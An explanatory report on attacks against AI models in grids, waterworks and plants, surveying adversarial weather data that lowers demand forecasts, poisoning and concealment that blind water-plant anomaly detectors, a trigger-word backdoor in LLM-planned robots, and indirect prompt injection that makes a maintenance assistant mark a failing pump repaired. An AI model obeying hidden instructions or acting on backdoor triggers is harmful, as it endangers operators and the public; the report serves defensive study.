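# Attacks on and failures of AI in power grids, water systems and industrial plants

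## What AI does in grids, waterworks and plants, and how it can go wrong

Electricity grids, water systems and factories depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers have long used statistical models in this work. More recently they have added machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past data instead of following rules written by people. These models forecast a city's power demand for the next day, flag odd readings at a water treatment works and estimate when a pump will wear out. In fewer places, they adjust the equipment themselves. Operators are also starting to use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, mostly on the business side.

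A model can give a wrong answer because someone fed it deceptive input or tampered with its training data, but it can also fail without an attack. The physical result depends heavily on how the plant uses the answer. A bad maintenance prediction may lead to an unnecessary pump replacement, while a bad control decision can drain a tank.

### One reading, from the tank to the office

Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to describe the path of a reading such as the water level in a town's storage tank. The model sorts industrial devices and networks into levels from 0 (the equipment that touches the physical process) to 5 (the corporate network). In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, give examples of AI use across these levels.

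At level 0, a sensor turns the water level into an electrical signal. Engineers use the sensor's data to train AI models or to look for significant deviations. At level 1, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the signal and starts a pump when the water falls too low. Some modern PLCs also run a lightweight model, for instance to balance load or detect anomalies on the spot. Level 2 holds SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers the controllers' data and shows it to operators. A model at this level can compare readings from the tank with those from the pumps and flows around it and warn of early signs of equipment trouble.

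The reading then goes to the historian, a level 3 database that stores past sensor readings and equipment states. A maintenance model can use months of this history to estimate when the pump will need service. Levels 4 and 5 cover business systems, where an LLM might turn exported plant data into a report or a draft work order. Other models compare OT data with office-network data to look for intruders.

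One sensor can feed several models, so a fault in it can reach all of them. An error in a model's output affects a pump only when a person or a program sends a command based on that output.

CISA and ASD's ACSC call a system passive when it makes recommendations and active when it directly influences control. They worry that a problem in an active system can escalate before operators become aware of it. With a passive system, someone has the chance to object, but may stop using it out of habit. A control-room engineer who has followed a forecast every day for two years and found it accurate may stop checking it, and the forecast then in effect controls the grid. The agencies warn that operators who depend on AI in this way can miss safety-critical information that the AI missed, and can lose the skill of running the equipment by hand.

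### How attackers can target a model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI. It treats predictive AI, which outputs a number or a category, separately from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Most industrial applications of AI are still predictive.

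The taxonomy classifies attacks first by when they happen, during training or after deployment, and then by what the attacker wants. An availability attack stops people from getting timely and reliable service from the model. An integrity attack makes the model produce outputs that suit the attacker, and a privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model.

The taxonomy also records the attacker's capabilities. An attacker might control some of the training data, the labels on training examples (such as "normal" or "faulty"), the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use. An attacker with less access might only be able to send the model queries and read the replies.

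Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internals and training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model except, perhaps, its answers to queries. Many realistic intruders in a plant would probably fall in between. For example, someone who has copied the historian has much of the data that the site's models learned from, but not the models themselves. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that centralising operational data helps an attacker design a more targeted physical effect.

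**Evasion.** In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a trained model's inputs so that it gives a wrong output. An early formulation, for image classifiers, is an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here x is the true input, δ is the change the attacker adds, f is the model and t is the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change, measured by ‖δ‖₂, that makes the model output t. For example, f could be an anomaly detector at a waterworks, a model that learns normal operation and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. Then x is the set of readings during an attack on the pumps, and t is "normal".

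An attacker choosing the perturbation δ is more constrained in a plant than in a photograph. The attacker can alter only the signals within reach, and the altered values have to make physical sense together. For example, they cannot show a tank filling while its only inlet is shut. Vassilev and colleagues report a similar difficulty in attacks on network-traffic classifiers, where methods from continuous domains such as images produced examples that could not exist as real traffic.

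A black-box attacker can search for a working δ by querying the model, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can instead train a substitute model, build the attack against it, and then use that attack on the real target. A detector deep inside a plant network is harder to query than a cloud service, so the substitute method seems more plausible in OT.

**Poisoning** means corrupting a model's training data, or the model itself, so that it learns the wrong thing. An attacker with write access to a grid operator's historian, the database that stores its past operating data, could scatter false consumption records through it to make every later demand forecast unreliable. This would be an availability attack. Altering only the records for very hot days would be a targeted integrity attack, which would be harder to notice because the forecast would stay accurate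 for most of the year.

Attackers can also poison the model's parameters directly. A supplier might ship a tampered model. Federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, gives attackers another route. If ten water utilities trained a pump-fault model this way, one compromised utility could send updates that corrupt it for the other nine.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that stays dormant until a chosen pattern appears in the input. *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words* (gHale, 2026) reports that computer scientists at Binghamton University demonstrated one in robots whose task plans come from an LLM. Trigger words hidden in the model could make a robot leave its plan and take dangerous actions that might injure an operator. Industrial arms in factories depend on the same kind of task plan, though the attack was demonstrated only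 in research and was not based on a factory incident.

Energy-latency attacks use inputs that make a model consume more energy or take longer to answer. Researchers have developed them for vision and language models. A similar attack on a load-balancing model in a substation controller could make it reply correctly but too late, because timing requirements there can be strict.

**Privacy.** An attacker who queries a model may be able to reconstruct training records, infer whether a particular record was among them, or copy the model. A chemical plant's temperatures and flow rates, for example, might reveal a secret recipe. Such measurements are normally short-lived, but CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that a model trained on them can retain them in statistical form for much longer.

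**Prompt injection.** Generative AI adds misuse to attackers' goals, which means trying to get round the restrictions a developer has put on a model. It also adds prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in text it reads because it cannot reliably distinguish authoritative instructions from untrusted content. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on LLM agents, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, from indirect injection, in which the model takes in the instruction from a document, email or web page.

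A water utility might use an AI maintenance assistant to read contractors' fault reports. An instruction hidden in a report could lead the assistant to mark a failing pump as repaired. If the assistant is an agent, meaning that it can call other software, the hidden instruction can also affect which tool it calls, what values it passes, and how it interprets the result.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, finds that prompt injection attacks have moved from impractical white-box settings towards black-box attacks on working agents. Some defences keep untrusted data away from the agent's control flow, but they may severely reduce its usefulness in complex tasks. In a plant, the risk depends heavily on whether the agent has write access. An assistant that sees only exported data cannot open a valve, but it can still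 mislead the person operating it.

### Failures with no attacker

Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their taxonomy. For a plant it may well be the more frequent problem.

Model drift is a loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. For example, if a factory replaces a motor and the new one vibrates differently, the maintenance model starts to report faults in a healthy machine because it was trained on the old motor's vibrations.

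Bad sensor data affects models both when they run and when they are retrained. A level sensor that sticks at its last value misleads every model using it that day. Its readings are also stored in the historian, the plant's database of past measurements. If engineers later retrain a model on those readings, they contaminate the training data, which means it contains bad records, whether from an attacker or a mistake. Good data is also scarce for safety-related edge cases, where it matters most, because these cases are difficult to capture.

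LLMs have their own kind of failure, hallucination, in which they give a plausible but false answer. An engineer who asks for a valve's pressure limit may get a number in the right units that appears in no manual. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

False alarms wear operators down, and even a low error rate produces many of them. An anomaly detector that checks a plant once a minute does so 525,600 times a year. If 0.1% of those checks raise a false alarm, operators get roughly ten false alarms a week. If one real attack happened that year, operators would have to pick out its alarm from more than 500 false ones.

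### Why an operator may not be able to tell the difference

Most of these problems look alike from the control room, where they appear as a wrong number or an alarm that fails to sound. Slow poisoning resembles drift, a falsified reading resembles a broken sensor, and an assistant that has followed a hidden instruction can give the same kind of answer as one that has made something up. Inspecting the model is little help, since it is often hard to establish why it produced a particular output.

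The operator's screen may also be wrong. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a federal advisory of 22 July 2026 described Iranian hackers who altered the logic in water-system PLCs, "allowing systems to enter unsafe conditions without notifying operators of the anomalies." The security firm Palo Alto Networks later found that an Iran-linked group had learned to rewrite control logic and fake the values operators see, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026).

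Any model that takes its data from the same controllers receives the same false values as the operator. If those readings look normal, an anomaly detector will not raise an alarm, even if the intruder doesn't know the detector exists. Telling sabotage from a fault then requires evidence from outside that data path, such as a gauge on the tank itself or a comparison of the controller's program with a clean copy.

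### The public record as of December 2026

We found no confirmed attack on an AI model inside OT in a web search, a search of news from September 2026 onwards, or the main text of an annual incident review. We did not search the AI Incident Database or MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues that might list one. Vassilev and colleagues describe real-world evasion attacks, but the prominent ones they discuss involve face recognition, phishing detection and malware classification.

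Attacks on controllers, by contrast, were common in 2026. In July, a coordinated intrusion disabled controllers at more than 30 Minnesota water systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*). Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents from 27 July onwards, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers reached the controllers over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, so staff could no longer monitor or control the connected equipment. Some sites lost pressure and some flooded.

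CISA (2026) added that the activity had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the agency later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July alone, most commonly through a PLC wired to a cellular modem. Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. In their notice, the FBI and EPA mention no AI model among the targets.

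In recent incidents involving AI, it was mostly the attackers who used it. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that US officials warned in August 2026 of an AI-generated script aimed at a device common in critical infrastructure. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intruder at a Mexican water utility who used commercial AI models to look for a way into the control systems but failed to get in.

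It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of known cases is. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 the year before, and found that 65% of the public reports gave too little detail to show how the attack had impaired operations. Reports that thin could easily omit a corrupted model. It also predicts that even state-backed teams will use the cheapest tools that will do the job. Few attackers have a reason to study the model behind a controller while controllers are exposed to the open internet, which seems a likelier explanation for the gap than any special robustness in the models. The count also covers only deliberate attacks, so it would exclude a plant that flooded because of model drift.

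## Electricity demand forecasts: false weather data and unfamiliar conditions

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match at every moment, and many power stations need hours to start. Operators therefore use a forecast of the next day's demand, or "load", to choose which generators will run. The forecasting model usually takes in recent demand, the hour, the day of the week and a weather forecast. The weather forecast mostly comes from an outside company over the internet, so most research on attacks has concentrated on it.

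### From the forecast to the running generators

Engineers call the day-ahead step unit commitment. A program searches for the cheapest schedule of generators that covers the forecast demand in every hour, counting both running and start-up costs. The schedule must stay within each generator's limits, such as its maximum output, the shortest time it can stay on or off, and how fast its output can rise or fall (its ramp rate). The operator also keeps some spinning reserve, which is spare capacity on generators that are already running. During the day, a second program, called economic dispatch, divides the actual demand among those generators.

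If the forecast is too high, the operator pays to start a generator it doesn't need. If it is too low, too few generators are running, and a large station that is switched off can't start quickly enough to help. Once the reserve runs out, supply can't meet demand and the operator has to cut off some customers, which is called load shedding.

Suppose the true demand will be 9,000 MW, the forecast is 8,000 MW and the operator keeps a 3% reserve. The running generators can supply 8,000 × 1.03 = 8,240 MW, which is 760 MW, or about 8%, short of demand. If the forecast were 10,000 MW, 1,300 MW of capacity would sit idle, which is expensive but leaves no customers without power. With this reserve, a shortage begins when the forecast is more than about 2.9% below true demand. Real generators come in large units, so there is usually a little more spare capacity than this calculation assumes.

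Wind and solar forecasts matter too, because other power stations have to supply whatever demand wind and solar do not meet. A wind forecast that is 1,000 MW too high therefore leaves the same gap as a demand forecast that is 1,000 MW too low.

### False temperatures in a simulated Swiss grid

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, gave an early demonstration that false weather data could cause such a shortage. Theirs is an evasion attack that changes only the temperatures going into the model. The attacker's aim is an optimisation problem:

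minimise γ · f(x, T + δ) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here f is the forecast, T is the list of temperatures, δ is the list of changes to them, and x stands for the other inputs, such as past demand and the time of day. The attacker changes no temperature by more than ε, so that the false values still look plausible. The attack pushes the forecast down when γ is 1 and up when γ is −1.

Chen and colleagues tried two black-box versions of the attack. In one, the attacker works out the false temperatures using a substitute model trained on historical data. In the other, the attacker queries the real model, which is conceivable where a company sells forecasts as an online service.

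Chen and colleagues trained three neural networks on hourly Swiss demand from 2015 to 2017 and on weather forecasts for major Swiss cities. They then used the networks' forecasts to run a simulated power system with seven generators, a total capacity of 11,900 MW and a 3% reserve. Demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW.

On clean data, the networks had an average error of about 1.5–1.7%. With temperature changes of up to 4°F (2.2°C), the error rose to 9–13%. The query attack did more damage than the substitute-model attack on all three networks. Even changes of at most 1°F moved one network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours.

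The attacker then pushed the forecast down over ten simulated weeks. Load shedding occurred on 19 of the 70 days (27%) when the attacker used the substitute model and on 22 days (31%) when the attacker used queries. In one example, the false forecast left a 1,500 MW generator switched off during the peak. The simulated country had enough power stations to cover normal peak demand, but too few were running. Pushing the forecast up raised costs but did not cause load shedding. On some days the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000.

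### How much of this would happen on a real grid

The forecast errors seem more reliable than the load-shedding figures, because Chen and colleagues do not report how often load shedding occurred with clean forecasts. Clean forecasts had an average error of 1.5%, but the error could still have exceeded the 3% reserve in some hours, so a few of the days with load shedding might have had shortages anyway. The running generators also failed to keep up with a steep change in demand on 86–90% of days, so the seven generators may have been barely adequate to begin with.

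The substitute model also gives the attacker an advantage, because it was trained on the same data as the target. An outsider probably would not have that data, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that different data could weaken the attack. They did not test whether a detector would catch the false temperatures, but they judged that the altered curves looked similar to the originals.

The simulation leaves out power lines. Chen and colleagues expect that including their capacity limits would make the damage worse, and they may be right, since a line can overload even when total supply is sufficient. But the simulation also leaves out imports from neighbouring countries, human forecasters who might question an odd number, and corrections during the day, all of which would reduce the damage. If demand has been running far above the forecast since dawn, someone will probably notice by mid-morning,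 which may leave time to start another generator before the evening peak.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools that ERCOT already uses. One forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other forecasts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers such as cryptocurrency miners that can cut their use quickly. The paper does not explain how ERCOT forecasts total demand, so these tools are only a partial guide to how much correction to expect.

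Each tool averages the results of seven models, and a separate neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. The models retrain at the start of every day on the previous 240 hours of data, and the forecasts update every hour.

Hourly updates look like the best protection here, because an attacker would have to keep up the deception all day. Averaging probably helps less than one might hope, because false temperatures misled all three of the Swiss networks, and averaging doesn't cancel errors that are in the same direction. Daily retraining removes bad records after ten days, but until then a single corrupted day makes up a tenth of the training data.

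False records in the demand history can distort forecasts even when the model is a plain linear regression. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) considers attackers who raise a random share of past demand values, which often leads the model to overestimate future demand. It cites a 2018 cyberattack on a major US load-forecasting provider as one reason for concern, but does not report that the attack altered any forecasts.

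It is also unclear how quickly an operator would notice bad inputs. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous data fed into its dispatch program. Its rule-based checks were slow and error-prone, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months, even though presumably nobody was trying to hide them.

### Wind maps, missing data and recovery from a blackout

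Some forecasting models are much easier for an attacker to mislead than others. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, compared two models. One forecasts the output of a single wind farm from a short series of wind speeds, and the other forecasts wind power output for all of Germany from weather maps of 100 by 85 points. The attacker knew the models' internals but could change each wind speed by only about 0.5 metres per second.

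The error rose from 12.90% to 15.30% of installed capacity for the single-farm model and from 5.24% to 46.18% for the Germany model. Germany had 63.9 GW of wind capacity in 2021, so an error of 46% would be almost 30 GW.

Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on either model, so an ordinary test with noisy data would have missed the problem. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs is the cause. A map gives the attacker thousands of values to change slightly, and the effects can add up.

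Their figures also provide the basis for a simple check. According to the power curve of a common German turbine, a change of 0.5 metres per second in wind speed should never change the output by more than 10% of rated power. An operator could use such a curve to calculate the output from the wind speeds, even if they are false, and compare it with the model's forecast, where a discrepancy of 40% would stand out.

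An attacker can also block weather data, which is easier than falsifying it. The operator then has to fill the gap, for instance with an average value. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, found that blocking more than three of the six weather inputs rarely added much to the effect. When the aim was to lower the demand forecast, which is the dangerous direction, blocking consistently had a larger effect than falsifying. Equipment failures also cause missing data, so this weakness matters even without an attacker, although a random failure will seldom hit the worst combination of inputs.

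*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) includes the power lines that the Swiss simulation left out. It simulates recovery from a blackout on a modified version of a standard test network with 123 connection points. The network splits into four microgrids, small sections that restart separately and reconnect customers in stages. Operators plan the stages using demand forecasts, and the attacker falsifies the weather data behind some of those forecasts.

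Altering just four weather entries left 81% of one microgrid's demand unrestored. Two other microgrids failed at a later stage, with about 22% and 1% unrestored, and the fourth recovered normally. In the worst case, the plan assumed a demand of 2,822 kW and the actual demand was 2,844 kW, a difference of less than 1%. The same microgrid had absorbed a gap of 21 kW in the first stage, but in the second stage, limits on how fast its power sources could raise their output took effect, and it could not cover the gap.

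Chao and colleagues count a stage as failed when their program finds no workable solution. A real crew could perhaps leave one street disconnected and carry on, so the 81% may be too pessimistic. Still, a restarting grid has very little slack, and an error that would be trivial on a normal day can matter. The vulnerability lies in a few inputs. Changing ten well-chosen weather entries increased the forecast error two to three times as much as a standard attack did, so it makes sense for operators to check those entries first.

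The false data could also enter earlier, in the observations used to make the weather forecast. Leading meteorological institutions are exploring AI weather models, and *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that falsified observations can change such a model's forecasts of extreme weather while barely affecting the statistics of the input data. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) describes an attack that made an AI weather model predict a false temperature event. An operator can catch tampering on one internet connection by comparing two weather providers, but their forecasts may well agree if both start from the same false observations.

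*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examines forecasts of electricity prices, which factories can use to decide when to run their machines. Stronger attacks caused larger forecast errors but also distorted the input data more visibly, which generally makes an attack easier to spot. The study treats an attack rate of 0.1, on its own scale, as the highest that could stay hidden.

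### Training on false data, and what it costs

The most common defence in this research is adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on deliberately falsified inputs paired with the correct answers. In its standard form this is also an optimisation problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the correct answer and the loss measures the error. Each round of training searches for the most harmful permitted change to each example, then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the changed example.

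Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, used a faster method to train a model that forecasts the next day's average demand from the past week's demand. They made the false examples once, before training, by scaling or ramping past values. This model did better than an ordinary one under strong attacks, but slightly worse under weak attacks or no attack.

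In all three studies that tested it, adversarial training made the forecasts less accurate on clean data:

| Study | What the model forecasts | Clean-data error, ordinary training | Clean-data error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Next-day demand | 7.6% | about 9.8% |
| Xu and Teng | Demand | 6.07% | 6.88–6.95% |
| Heinrich and colleagues | Wind power, all Germany | 5.24% | 6.22% |
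| Heinrich and colleagues | Wind power, single farms | 12.90% | 13.24% |

The wind errors are percentages of installed capacity and the demand errors are percentages of actual demand, so only the change within each row is comparable.

The defence seems worthwhile for the Germany wind model. It cut the model's error under attack from 46.18% to 7.77% and raised its error on ordinary days by about one percentage point. The single-farm model was already fairly robust and gained little. Xu and Teng's training cut the effect of blocked data by more than half.

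It's less clear that a hardened model is worth using for demand forecasts. Its extra error would raise the operator's fuel and reserve costs every day to guard against an attack that may never come. Tang and colleagues suggest switching to the hardened model only when an anomaly detector raises an alarm. That would avoid most of the cost, but the model wouldn't protect against attacks the detector missed.

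Detectors of falsified data have become fairly good, at least in tests. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, built one that checks consumption data for forecasting models based on large language models adapted to time series. Its best version reached an F1 score above 0.91 on every combination of dataset and attack. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The anomaly detection built into a commercial forecasting model never scored above 0.32 on the same tests.

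Discarding suspicious data would leave the forecaster with no input, so Shi and colleagues also try to repair it. Their program finds a similar stretch in the same customer's clean history and uses it to set how strongly it smooths the suspicious readings. This removed about 62% of the error in the data when there was plenty of history from the same season, but 29% in rare events. The program classified 55% of the rejected data as fit for repair in those events, and almost one repair in ten made the forecast worse.

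This weakness is a problem in a record heatwave, when a grid may have little capacity to spare and genuine data will also look unusual.

### Large errors without an attacker

Extreme weather does not always make forecasting harder. In *R²Energy* (2026), a benchmark for wind and solar forecasts, solar forecasts improved during heatwaves because the skies were clear and stable. Turbulent wind was harder to forecast. Some models smoothed out its rapid swings as noise, which could give an operator a steady forecast when the wind was changing quickly. More complex models were not reliably more robust.

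ERCOT has published an example of a learned model performing poorly under ordinary conditions. In a typical week, its forecast for large flexible loads had an average error of 6.62%, but between 4 and 7 p.m. the error was 16.01%, or about 449 MW. ERCOT does not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that these customers switch off when evening prices rise, which is hard to predict from ten days of history. ERCOT lists forecasting how demand responds to prices as a possible future use of machine learning.

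That evening error is larger in percentage terms than the average error in any of the Swiss attacks, but in megawatts it is only about 0.3% of ERCOT's installed capacity of 142,600 MW. The simulated attacker at times lowered the Swiss forecast by more than 1,000 MW, over 8% of that system's capacity. A reserve can absorb a 16% error in one small part of demand much more easily than a 10% error in total demand.

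ERCOT's figure also counts all forecast errors, whether too high or too low. Some of them probably left the grid with more power than it needed, whereas an attacker can make every hour's forecast too low.

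## Attack detectors at water testbeds: disguised readings and contaminated training data

An attack detector at a waterworks learns from the plant's own sensor records. If those records are wrong, the detector can learn to ignore the attacks it is meant to catch. Recordings of real attacks are scarce, so much of the research uses two testbeds at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD).

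### Two small waterworks in Singapore

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a miniature treatment plant that purifies about 19 litres a minute. Water flows from a storage tank through chemical treatment, fine filters, ultraviolet lamps and reverse osmosis, and a sixth stage uses the rejected water to clean the filters. For the best-known dataset, described in SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, researchers recorded data from 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). They ran the plant normally for seven days and launched 41 attacks over another four, though researchers who use the data usually count 36.

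Many of the attacks falsify a tank's level reading. If the reading is low when the tank is full, the PLC keeps the inlet open and the tank overflows. If the reading is too high, a pump can keep running until the tank is empty, which may damage the pump.

The Water Distribution testbed (WADI) carries water from SWaT and the public supply through two elevated reservoirs to six consumer tanks. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the testbed's main dataset covers 123 sensors and actuators over 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks.

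Even these datasets had bad records in their "normal" data. The first SWaT recording began while the plant was emptying a storage tank, a maintenance task that took 30 minutes. The WADI recording included periods when the plant was unstable. SUTD later issued versions without these records, but a detector trained on the originals would have learned them as normal.

### How a detector learns normal operation

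One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then estimates the original readings from them. Engineers train it only on normal data, so it learns how the plant's readings usually fit together. For example, the level in a tank should fall when a pump is emptying it and the inlet is shut. If the sensor reports a steady level instead, the network estimates a lower one, and the gap suggests something is wrong.

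A typical alarm rule uses the largest gap across all the sensors:

r(t) = maxᵢ |x̂ᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t)|

alarm if r(t) > τ at every moment in a short window

Here xᵢ(t) is the reading from sensor i at time t, x̂ᵢ(t) is the rebuilt value and τ is the alarm threshold. The gap must stay large throughout the window, so a brief spike does not set off the alarm.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simpler way to rebuild readings. It finds the few combinations of sensor readings that account for most of the variation in normal data and rebuilds each record from those alone. An LSTM autoencoder is more complex and rebuilds a sequence of readings over time instead of the readings from a single moment.

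A nearest-neighbour detector stores normal records and measures how far a new record is from, say, the fifth-closest stored record. A large distance means the plant has rarely been in a similar state.

### Disguised readings

Most early research on fooling these detectors concerned evasion attacks. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Erba, Taormina and colleagues altered 4 of 82 WADI readings and cut an autoencoder's recall, the share of attack records it caught, from 0.68 to 0.12. In that test, the attacker knew the detector's internals. An attacker who lacked that knowledge and could falsify only the sensors on one PLC cut recall to 0.36.

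A cruder disguise is to replay old readings from a normal day. On a simulated water network with 43 readings, replaying all of them reduced the detector's recall to zero. Replaying only some usually raised more alarms than using no disguise, until the attacker controlled about 40. The readings depend on one another, so a replayed tank level may not fit the current pump and flow readings.

This protection was weaker on WADI, where a well-chosen partial replay reduced recall. Replay limited to the sensors of a single PLC, though, lowered recall only from 0.68 to 0.64.

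Erba and colleagues also tested their disguises on the running WADI testbed. The detector caught four of five manipulations when undisguised and none when disguised, although the attacker in this test could alter every reading.

### Detectors that keep learning

Pumps wear and operating conditions change, so engineers often retrain a detector on recent data. An attacker who controls a sensor can poison this data before the real attack by shifting the sensor's readings gradually enough to avoid an alarm. The shifted readings enter the training data, and the retrained detector then accepts a slightly larger shift.

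Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, express the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

minimise over P: L(A, w*)

where w* = the detector's parameters after training on D and P

subject to no alarms on P and no alarms on V

Here D is the genuine training data, P is the false data, A is the planned attack, V is clean normal data and L is the detector's error on the attack. The attacker wants this error small so that the attack looks normal. The two conditions keep the false data hidden and stop the detector from behaving oddly on ordinary days.

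In their tests the attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. They tried seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank level. The attacker could hide all seven from a detector that examined two consecutive records at a time, and six from one that examined 30. Hiding the six from the second detector took between 5 and 39 stretches of false data.

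Earlier that year, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Can't Boil This Frog*. Their detector resisted all ten SWaT attacks they tested at full strength. Weaker versions of four attacks got through, but modelling two more related sensors stopped three of them, and a lower alarm threshold stopped the fourth.

The difference is probably due in large part to how the studies represented the attacks. The earlier study used the recorded values, some of which were far outside the normal range. One tank sensor reached 1.81 on a scale where 1 was the highest level in the training data. The later study recreated the attacks by shifting normal data, because the dataset doesn't show the true water levels during an attack. These shifts were no larger than the sensor's whole normal range. This suggests that gradual poisoning can hide a moderate falsification but can't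 easily hide an extreme one.

Recorded data also doesn't change in response to an attack. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, therefore moved to the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. Its controllers responded to each false reading by moving valves, which changed other readings and could reveal the attack. The false data could also shut the plant down before the planned attack.

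Poisoning still worked in all four scenarios, after 4 to 11 rounds of false data. But the attacker needed two extra models to predict how the plant would react, and trained them on many runs of the same simulator. An intruder could hardly do that many trial runs on a working plant without someone noticing.

### Attack records in the training archive

Many operators train detectors offline, using files exported from the historian. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested what happens when those files contain bad records. They trained eleven detectors on SWaT data with three kinds of contamination:

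- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen attack records to the normal data.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- **Feature noise** adds small random errors to genuine normal records.

The number of added or altered records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of normal training records. Such contamination can happen without an intruder if someone forgets to label an attack, misaligns the event log with the sensor data or merges the wrong files.

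With 1% random injection, the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 score fell from 0.848 to 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's fell from 0.881 to 0.440. PCA's score fell by at most 0.045 under any kind or amount of contamination. The table covers seven of the detectors, and its lowest scores are calculated from the largest losses that Ozbek and colleagues report.

| Detector | How it judges a record | F1, clean training data | Lowest F1, contaminated training data | Attack records missed, clean training data |
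|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Rebuilds a sequence of 30 records | 0.881 | 0.439 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded its surroundings are with those of its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.216 | 14% |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilds a single record | 0.867 | 0.565 | 20% |
| Nearest neighbour | Measures distance to the fifth-closest record | 0.848 | 0.200 | 23% |
| One-class SVM | Draws a boundary around normal records | 0.814 | 0.746 | 29% |
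| PCA | Rebuilds a record from the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 0.768 | 31% |
| Isolation forest | Counts the random cuts needed to separate a record from the rest | 0.733 | 0.733 | 42% |

About 12% of the SWaT records in this test come from attacks, so an alarm that never switched off would score about 0.217. The nearest-neighbour detector's lowest score was slightly below that.

Similarity-targeted injection was often less harmful than random injection at low budgets. Feature noise had little effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one fairly small noise level, so a sensor with a large, steady error could do more damage.

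### Why 500 records can be enough

The nearest-neighbour detector used a sample of 50,000 training records, so 1% contamination means about 500 attack records. Suppose an intruder falsifies a tank level. With clean training data, even the fifth-closest stored record is far from the falsified reading, because the plant is never in that state during normal operation. If just five of the 500 attack records come from a similar attack, the fifth-closest record is very near, and the new attack looks normal despite the 49,500 clean records.

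PCA depends on the overall variation in the data, which a few records barely change. Suppose the attack records average three standard deviations from the normal mean on one sensor, with a similar spread. If they make up 1% of the training data, they move the mean by 0.03 standard deviations and increase the standard deviation by about 4%, so the attack still stands out. An isolation forest is similarly protected because each tree uses only 256 records, of which two or three would come from attacks.

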